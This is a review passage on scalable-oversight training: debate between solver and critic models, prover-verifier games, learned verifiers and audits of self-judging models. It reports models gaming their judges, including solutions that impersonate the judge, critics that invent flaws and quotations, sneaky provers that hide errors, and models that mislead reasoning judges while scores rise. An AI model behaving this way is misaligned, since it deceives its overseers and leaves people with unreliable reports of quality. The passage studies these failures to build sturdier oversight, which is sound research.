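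The player model is in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen. The judge solves 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems by itself. The player model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The problems resemble AIME competition problems and have known answers, but the reward uses those answers only in a separate RLVR run, which serves as an approximate upper limit.

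The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward $r$ is the share in her favour, and Bob's is $1-r$, so if six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, which doesn't change the best strategies. Penalties also apply for breaking the required format and for writing overly long critiques.

For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it and continues the debate from each one to the end. Only the sampled turn contributes to the update, so about half of each batch trains Alice and half trains Bob. Arnesen and colleagues also branched their debates to compare alternative speeches, but assigned each debater an answer to defend. Alice chooses her own answer, and she gains from defending a wrong one only if the judge accepts it.

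After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first turn. Bob's role is to make her reward more accurate, so Kenton and colleagues do not mind if he lies, as long as her solutions improve.

### How the single player won over the judge

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers for wrong solutions. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts 65 of them along with 10 wrong ones, the MCC is 0.63. If the judge later accepts 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93 and the MCC falls to 0.25, although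 Alice is no better at mathematics.

Similarly, in the single-player runs the reward kept rising while the MCC declined, and accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Alice began to insert comments written as if by the judge or by Bob, who was not present in these runs. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such impersonation 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

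In one problem, letters 1 to 9 arrive at an office in order during the day. Each goes on top of a pile, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice noticed that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might remain, assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next, and answered $2^7=128$. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

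The solution did not examine this assumption. Instead, it included imagined reactions, such as "Bob can't find flaws" and a prediction of an easy win. The judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

### What changed with a critic

Under debate, the MCC stayed level for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly but held near its peak instead of falling. Alice still relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but the impersonation did not develop.

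Bob's best critiques identified real mistakes. In one problem, Alice had to minimise the product of two sums that add up to 8. She worked out that a cubic equation had to have three positive roots, then used a boundary value without checking that it met this condition. Bob, limited to 100 words, correctly pointed out that the equation has only one real root at that value. Her error led to an answer of about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against her.

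Other critiques had less substance. Bob learned to object to ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won him a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did, even when his prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Training rewarded him for every rejection, so following that instruction would have lowered his reward.

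### Performance gap recovered

The highest accuracy on held-out problems under each method was:

| Training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single player with judge | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Debate with judge | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| RLVR with true answers | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the single-player result and the RLVR result that debate makes up:

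$$\frac{0.7474-0.7263}{0.7730-0.7263}=\frac{0.0211}{0.0467}\approx 0.45$$

Debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap, but that is only 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. The percentage recovered is also sensitive to small errors, because the gap is under five points and the RLVR figure comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 66 per cent of the gap if the true RLVR peak were 75.85 per cent, or 23 per cent if debate's true peak were 73.69 per cent.

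The evidence that debate peaked higher at all is better, and comes from three single-player runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is higher. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Comparing peaks also makes the single-player method look better than it would be in practice. A developer needs the answer key to find the peak, and a developer who had the key wouldn't need the judge. Without it, the developer would see only a rising reward and would probably train past the peak. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the sustained accuracy more important than the extra two points.

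A difference in learning speed complicates this comparison. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by three quarters to keep two-player training stable. Alice also trained on only half of each batch. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in exploitation, and a lower rate can sometimes raise the peak too. It less clearly explains the absence of impersonation or the steady accuracy over the last 60 per cent of training. A single-player run at the lower rate would show how much the rate contributes.

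Matches between players from different stages of training suggest that learning had largely finished by then. Alice improved against a fixed Bob for roughly the first 40 per cent of the run, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice for roughly the first 25 per cent. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, and they do not know why self-play stalled with accuracy still 2.6 points below the RLVR peak.

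### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In a second set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. This judge can hardly solve the problems alone, so it has to rely more on the players.

The single player now exploited the judge faster. Adding Bob slowed this down, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the standard judge. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the standard judge, which fits studies without reinforcement learning, where rebuttals also added little. A further turn may help only when the judge is too weak to assess the first two.

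The MCC under the weak judge with a rebuttal fell about as fast as under the standard judge without one, but it started lower. Kenton and colleagues infer that a judge's rate of decline may matter more than its initial quality.

The arguments did not improve as one would hope. In front of the weak judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or accusing her of misreading the problem. Alice replied with capital letters and accusations of her own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read her reply. In one debate, Bob told the judge to examine Alice's calculus without naming an error. Alice explained again why the step was valid, and the judge accepted her correct solution.

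### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tried prompting Alice to deceive the judge by solving the problem privately and then hiding one subtle mistake in the visible solution. Alice complied at first, but sometimes clumsily, as in one solution that contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer."

Accuracy started much lower than usual, but training raised it to a similar peak, and by then Alice was simply solving the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving a problem correctly is an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Accuracy also recovered in the single-player runs, so even without a critic, the judge's reward was enough to override the prompt. Debate again gave higher peak accuracy and a more stable judge.

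Under the weak judge, they also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict, and training did not correct him. He kept inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge believed. This is to be expected, because when Alice is right, a misleading Bob and an ordinary Bob are both rewarded for persuading the judge that she is wrong. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob.

Kenton and colleagues describe these prompts as a mild test. Training can remove an instruction's effect in a few hundred updates without any loss to the model, but a goal acquired in earlier training may be much harder to remove.

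### Tricks generalise better than mathematics

RLVR reached the highest accuracy but also showed the largest gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, this gap widened considerably for RLVR but only a little for the single player with a judge.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the difference between training and test results is small because the model learned to persuade the judge. A way of persuading the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some, so persuasion carries over to new problems more easily. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model a habit that appears everywhere. A developer who checked only whether the reward held up on new problems would miss this, since that is usually a good sign.

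### Teaching the critic with true answers

Bob stopped improving early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether it was unable to recognise mistakes. They froze Alice and trained Bob alone, this time using the true answers.

In one version, Bob earned a reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading his comments, and he improved slowly. Recognising a mistake was evidently easier than convincing the judge of it, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changed its first verdict.

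Elasky and colleagues found that debate between untrained models helps a weak judge only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bob's success as a classifier suggests that training can give a model this advantage if it lacks it at the start. Bob's difficulty in persuading the judge shows that the advantage may still do little to help the judge.

### When the critic exploits the judge

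Debate's success in these runs depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed.

Bob has an advantage because he moves second. He can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique he chooses. Once he wins every time, all her attempts earn the same reward and she has nothing to learn from.

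The prompt sets the word limit, and a penalty that grows with the number of excess words enforces it. The limit does not apply to Bob's private reasoning. Training went similarly under all three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even with the limits, he still blustered, using bold type and capitals and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

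The standard judge could often see through this. In one debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence, and Bob objected that she had contradicted herself in a special case. The judge checked the case, found no contradiction and accepted her answer.

Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players. But a restriction such as a word limit also constrains honest criticism. Some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, and a shortened explanation may not convince the judge.

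Several other remedies did worse than debate. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster exploitation, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy declined quickly after the peak. Debates that allowed draws and debates with a frozen critic did no better than the single player.

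This last result is evidence that Bob has to keep learning. It seems to conflict with the best-of-N experiments, in which choosing stronger critiques made no measurable difference, but those experiments never gave the proposer a chance to adapt to a fixed critic. In *RLAC*, Wu et al. (2026) trained a generator of factual text and code together with a critic, and also found that a critic that keeps learning works better than a fixed one.

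### Rising accuracy and a failing judge

In a 2026 forum update on debate training, another team reported a less reassuring result from a similar game. A proposer solves a mathematics problem, choosing its own answer, and a critic attacks the solution. In the longer of two versions, the proposer then replies and the critic speaks last. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Each training update used 64 problems with eight debates per problem, and a run of 100 updates cost about $250.

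Proposal accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate versions ended with higher accuracy than a proposer that faced the judge alone, but lower accuracy than RLVR. When the judge was another copy of Qwen, the methods' results were indistinguishable, apparently because that judge was nearly perfect at the start.

In the longer debate, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 updates, and the strong judge's fell more gradually. This was mainly because the judges increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to emphatically call every solution incomplete and inadequate. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then denounce the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

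Proposals kept improving while the judge got worse, which is possible if the judge still accepts correct proposals more often than wrong ones. Suppose half the proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge is right 75 per cent of the time, the average reward is 0.55, and a correct proposal earns 0.25 more than average. A harsh critic then cuts the acceptance rates to 20 and 5 per cent. The judge is now right only 57.5 per cent of the time, but a correct proposal still earns 0.075 more than average, so the training signal still favours correct proposals, though more weakly.

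Exploitation of the judge by the critic therefore does less damage than exploitation by the single player. A critic that exploits the judge lowers the reward for nearly all solutions, whereas a proposer that does so is rewarded for the exploit itself. The damage becomes severe only when the critic wins so often that correct and wrong solutions earn equally low rewards.

The team considered its results preliminary. The accuracy curves came from one random seed, the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the lone proposer, and they had not tested a frozen critic. They suggested penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is unfounded, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time.

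### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that a dishonest prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw, but their proof does not show that training will find the required strategies. Guan and Hou reported at a 2026 AAAI symposium that they had tried to train these strategies but failed.

Their task was QuALITY. The prover claimed that a certain answer was correct, and the estimator assigned probabilities to its subclaims. GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the last subclaim in each chain several times and took a majority vote. Both players began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, with separate weights. Guan and Hou later repeated the experiment with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

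The estimator learned from the checker's labels by minimising the Brier score, $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is its estimated probability that a subclaim is true and $y$ is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the subclaim is true. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

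Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 per cent, and its Brier score fluctuated widely. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were all close to 0.5, although it had the full story in its prompt. The prover's subclaims were barely related to one another or to the original claim. The prover's average reward was mostly negative with the smallest model and stayed near zero with the larger ones.

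Guan and Hou describe the outcome as degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. Their measurements fit "convey no information" better. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, the KL divergence between the trained prover and its starting point stayed almost flat, so the prover had barely changed and could hardly have learned to exploit anything. It updated only once every five iterations, or 20 times in a 100-iteration run.

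They also call the failure structural, not just a result of small scale. The limitations they list weaken that conclusion, since they used small models, shallow debates and noisy checking, with no direct training in splitting claims. An estimator cannot learn to judge subclaims that make no sense, and a prover learns little from an estimator that is guessing. They recommend testing the checker first, then training the estimator on clean subclaims, and only then letting the two players compete.

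### Why the results differ

The three training studies compare as follows:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Forum update | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama, 1B to 8B |
| Judge or checker | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Task | Competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Questions about long stories |
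| Solver's or prover's reward | Judge's verdict on the answer | Judge's verdict on the answer | Estimator's errors and correct answers |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | Gives probabilities only |
| Skill of solver or prover | Rose, then held | Rose | Did not improve |
| Judge or estimator | Stable for much longer | Declined | Did not improve |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from the forum update mainly to the update's easier problems. Qwen had nearly mastered those problems before training, and they think this is why the update's team limited the model's replies to 768 tokens. Part of the rise in accuracy could then come from Qwen learning to fit its solutions within that limit.

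A simpler explanation for the judge's decline is that the critic was allowed to write long critiques. A critique of 768 tokens can run to several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic dominate when they set no limit. Having the last word is not enough to explain the critic's dominance, because Bob also had the last word in their main experiment. If this is right, the word limit accounts for much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Running the forum team's game with critiques of 100 words would test this.

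Guan and Hou's failure has other causes. Model size and task probably contributed, but they don't fully explain it, because Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter debater on the same benchmark. That debater first imitated good speeches and then learned from thousands of comparisons between complete speeches. Guan and Hou's prover had no such preparation, made few updates and received a reward that depended on several unreliable steps in a row. Their experiment shows that it is hard to start training with this protocol, but not how competent players would behave under it.

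Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to debate, because when Bob disputes a step, the judge can often check it by calculation, as it did with the cubic equation. A judge has less to calculate when the claims concern unfamiliar technologies, and Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit for model judges in that setting.

Adding more model judges did not help there either. No panel of three to seven models was significantly more accurate after debate, whereas weighted voting among people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, and in mixed panels the pattern reversed. The eight verdicts in the DeepMind study all come from one model, so averaging them reduces random variation but not any consistent bias in the model.

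For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. This would reveal when a debater exploits the weaker judge's peculiarities, but not when it exploits a mistake that both judges make.

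## Learned verifiers and audits with a hidden answer key

In the DeepMind debate runs, the judge was frozen while both players learned to persuade it. A judge can also learn during training, as the verifier does in a prover-verifier game. Anil and colleagues tested that idea only on tiny tasks. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models from the GPT-4 family solving school mathematics problems.

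OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) is about training models to write legible solutions, meaning ones that a reader can easily check. A model trained only to reach correct answers began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less heavily optimised ones.

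### Helpful and sneaky provers

Each round of training has two phases. First, the verifier learns from labelled solutions to score correct ones above incorrect ones. Then the prover learns by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the verifier. The verifier is much smaller than the prover, and in the main runs it used about a thousandth as much pretraining compute. The prover is a single model that is prompted to be either helpful or sneaky. It should convince the verifier in both roles, with correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky. A program compares every final answer with the known one.

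The verifier scores several attempts at the same problem in the same role. If $V'$ is one attempt's score minus the average, its reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose four attempts score 3, 1, 1 and −1, for an average of 1. Only the first is above average, by 2. If its answer is correct, it earns 2 in the helpful role and −2 in the sneaky role. If its answer is wrong, it earns −2 in the helpful role and 2 in the sneaky role. The other three earn −1 in either role, whether or not their answers are correct. So a helpful prover loses less with a wrong solution that scores less than 1 above average than with a correct solution that scores below average.

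Kirchner and colleagues prioritised persuasion in the reward because training worked better that way. When they instead tried a fixed penalty for every answer that didn't fit the role, the two roles developed styles that even a very small model could tell apart. Since most helpful solutions were right and most sneaky ones wrong, the verifier could probably score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics.

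### Retraining on the solutions that fooled the verifier

A trick that fools a frozen judge once keeps working for the rest of training. The sneaky prover also found such tricks, and in the early rounds its wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. But the verifier's training data for the next round included those solutions, labelled as wrong, so the same trick no longer earned a reward.

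Each new verifier starts from the original weights and trains on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the untrained prover and all earlier rounds. The old solutions help keep the verifier from forgetting the prover's earlier tricks, much as a pool of past opponents does in self-play.

The sneaky prover needed more training steps in each round to fool the verifier. Because it shared weights with the helpful prover, interference between the roles could have slowed it. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers with separate provers trained only to deceive. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks could still exploit a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4.

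With a smaller verifier, a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A larger verifier, the same size as the prover, did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. If so, a copy of the player is a poor choice of judge.

Retraining the verifier helped even without the sneaky role. In another version, the prover maximised the verifier's score until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct, and the next verifier's training included those solutions. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit. But all these versions need a known answer to every training question. The game improves on training with those answers alone by producing solutions that people can check.

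### Human checks and the cost of clarity

To test legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after later training rounds. By the end, they did as well on its solutions as on the untrained prover's, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

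The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at spotting the errors in them over the rounds, which could mean the errors became subtler. But the ten people in this pilot saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may just have grown tired.

Training for legibility limited the gain in accuracy. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover improved only half as much as a prover trained for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the final accuracies as 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other. They argue that the gap arises because one model must both find the answer and explain it clearly. They instead train a solver for correctness, freeze it, and then train a translator to rewrite each solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the final answer.

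With Llama-2-7B, the solver scored 57.0 per cent on school mathematics, and the translator's output scored 56.9 per cent. Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game scored only 22.3 per cent, a far larger loss of accuracy than OpenAI's. They acknowledge that one possible reason is that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof. They also ran no tests with people, so the translator's effect on human readers is unknown.

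### Generators and verifiers that improve together

Most later work uses a learned verifier to improve reasoning rather than readability. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide the best-supported example in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where they trained a model to write mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, and even a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

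Shao and colleagues' verifier lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first its reward depended only on how close the score came to a human expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, they trained a second verifier to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Using the second verifier's rating in the reward raised the average quality of the first verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second verifier.

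The generator writes a proof and then assesses it. Apart from a format check, its reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score and $m$ is the quality of its assessment. With $m=1$, a correct proof that the generator recognises as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits that it is worthless and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect.

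As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose flaws the verifier can miss in a single reading. Experts labelled such proofs at first. In the last two rounds, a program labelled them instead. It ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the second verifier check every reported flaw. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or a 1 if no reading found a genuine flaw. Unclear cases were left out or went to experts. Training on these labels teaches the verifier to find flaws in one reading that previously took many readings to find.

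Human experts graded the final model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90. The verifier's approval therefore still corresponded to real proof quality after several rounds of training. The model used a lot of computation to get these scores, generating 64 initial proofs per problem, checking each 64 times and revising for up to 16 rounds. The experiments include no run with a verifier frozen after the first round, so they don't show how much the later training contributed.

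*RL Tango* (2025) includes such a control and uses only questions with known answers. The generator receives a reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for each step the verifier approves. The verifier receives its reward for correctly judging the whole solution. Trained this way, the generator averaged 46.1 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 per cent after training on final answers alone.

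The control used a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a list. Training both models together worked best. The generator ended up less accurate with a frozen verifier than with no verifier, and the verifier soon stopped improving when the generator was frozen. However, the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the frozen-verifier result mainly applies to bad verifiers that cannot improve.

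A learning verifier can also collapse. Early in training most solutions were wrong, and the verifier learned to reject everything, which is right 90 per cent of the time if 90 solutions in 100 are wrong. *RL Tango* countered this by weighting each solution by one over the square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or wrong. In this example, wrong solutions then count for three times as much in total as correct ones, instead of nine times.

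*RL Tango* uses known answers, and DeepSeekMath-V2 began with expert grades. *J-Zero* (2026) uses neither and trains a judge along with a proposer and a solver. It reports that improvement lasts longer when the judge keeps learning than when it is frozen. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a player that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on shared shortcuts. Both rewards would then keep rising, so only an audit could reveal the problem.

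### An audit of a model that judges itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran such an audit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and then judged them itself, without a reference answer. Training increased the probability of the answers it accepted relative to those it rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, but no opponent attacks the answers, so it resembles the single-player runs of Kenton and colleagues. Zhou used a hidden answer key to measure accuracy on 1,319 new questions.

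Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The gap therefore widened because of the judge's reward, not the training algorithm.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and asking for a short structured reply, to imitate a task at the limit of a model's ability. The judge already overstated accuracy by 0.51 before training, and training added another 0.23 to that error.

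Accuracy can also fall in such a run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, training with an exact checker raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With one of the flawed checkers, the true score fell to 0.667 while that checker's score was 0.940.

Zhou also derives a limit on the gap, which cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong.

The gap was 0.74, below the ceiling of 0.80 given by the final accuracy of 0.202. But no judge could produce a gap above this ceiling, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. Zhou's version uses the accuracy before training, which gives a ceiling of 0.79, and the gap could exceed that if training made the model less accurate.

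The limit still helps show that the danger lies in tasks where the model often makes mistakes. When the model could reason normally, it started at 84 per cent accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09.

### Other judges and panels of judges

If the model had learned only the quirks of one judge, other judges should have rejected its wrong answers. Zhou gave the same answers to models from other families and to a larger model from the same family. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted in one of the three runs.

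| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

After training, Llama accepted only about 65 per cent of correct answers, so its verdicts were a poor guide to which answers were right, even though it looks like the strictest judge. This weakness carried over to the panel, which rejected more than a third of the correct answers and passed 55 per cent of the wrong ones. Across all three runs, it passed an average of 65 per cent.

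A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If these three had erred independently, they would all have accepted a wrong answer in 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47 per cent of cases. They actually did so in 55 per cent, barely below the 56.8 per cent for Llama alone. Rewarding the model for satisfying the whole panel raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

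A stronger judge can still help on other tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that grade medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the reward rose sharply, but scores from a separate panel levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the reward and the panel's scores rose together. On HealthBench, an outside medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

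### Making the judge answer first

Zhou attributes the failure to having the judge read a finished answer, which it tends to rate by how plausible it looks. A tidy calculation with one wrong number looks plausible, and the model's wrong answers did become shorter and well structured, with errors in the arithmetic. All the judges share this tendency, which would explain why none of them caught the errors.

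When told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. The figure fell to 1.2 per cent on a sample of 128 questions, even though the judge could see the answer it was judging throughout. Hiding that answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97 per cent of correct answers.

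A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, so it should accept at most about 7 per cent of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9 per cent of them when prompted to recompute the answer, which suggests that it was copying from the answer it was given.

The remedy has the judge solve the problem first, but it also changes the rule for accepting an answer, so solving first may not explain the whole effect. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as the player, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write up to 256. Some of the first judge's advantage there may come from being able to reason at greater length.

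When Zhou used the blind solver's verdicts as the training reward, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the model from exploiting the judge, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat. Even using the true answers as the reward had added only three points in these short runs.

Exploitation appears in some runs but not others. When Gemma was both player and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A developer who audited only one of those two runs would have wrongly concluded that the set-up was safe.

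### Judges that cannot solve the problem

The limit on false approvals depends on the judge's ability. A judge that solves 30 per cent of problems could in principle accept up to 70 per cent of wrong answers, particularly if it makes the same mistakes as the solver. It would also reject correct answers it couldn't find itself. If the solver answered 80 of 100 problems correctly, the judge could approve at most 30 of those answers, so the reward would pull the solver towards the judge's level.

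Zhou tested weak judges on programming problems by letting each choose the best of 16 programs, which needs no training. The gap between the pass rate and the share of programs that really worked was:

| Judge | Shown the program | Solves first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Solving the problem first made the smallest judge worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The 8B judge improved, but a gap of 0.23 remained. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge has to assess the program instead of just matching answers. Running the code avoids this difficulty where tests exist. Debate can also help a weak judge by giving it a critic as capable as the solver.

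### Judges that reason before scoring

Essays and advice have no single correct answer for a judge to write down first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit on such tasks. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate the large model's reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training another model.

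With judges that did not reason, most models followed the familiar pattern of reaching the highest possible reward while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, so the training appeared to have succeeded.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what users asked, and did so consistently in more than 100 outputs. The same behaviour also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. There, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, close to the 92.4 per cent scored by o3, a much stronger model. Rewriting the gold standard's instructions to target the behaviour did not stop it.

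Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted this. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more often than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet they led to very different behaviour in training. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold standard's reasoning and may have inherited its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues left out that step for the judges, the models trained with them no longer scored well with the gold standard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may also share weaknesses, since both come from OpenAI.

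Kenton and colleagues suggested using a stronger judge, kept out of training, to monitor tasks without known answers. The gold standard was such a judge, and it gave the misleading outputs high scores. Developers may therefore need some labels from a source other than the judges. Moya and colleagues describe a method that audits some responses for correctness and uses this limited set of labels to correct the training updates. In a test with a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell, the correction reversed the decline. On open-ended tasks, people would have to read the outputs to provide the labels.

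## Models that write their own training tasks

The learned verifiers at OpenAI and DeepSeek checked answers to problems that people had collected. In a proposer-solver loop, the model writes the problems as well as solving them, so nobody has to collect them. This adds a second source of error in training, because a problem can be faulty even when the referee scores every answer to it as instructed.

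### The loop in Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, introduced a version on which several later studies build. One model plays both proposer and solver, and a Python interpreter is the referee. The only task that people supply is a trivial program that returns its input unchanged. Each round has five steps:

1. The proposer reads several earlier tasks from a growing store and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
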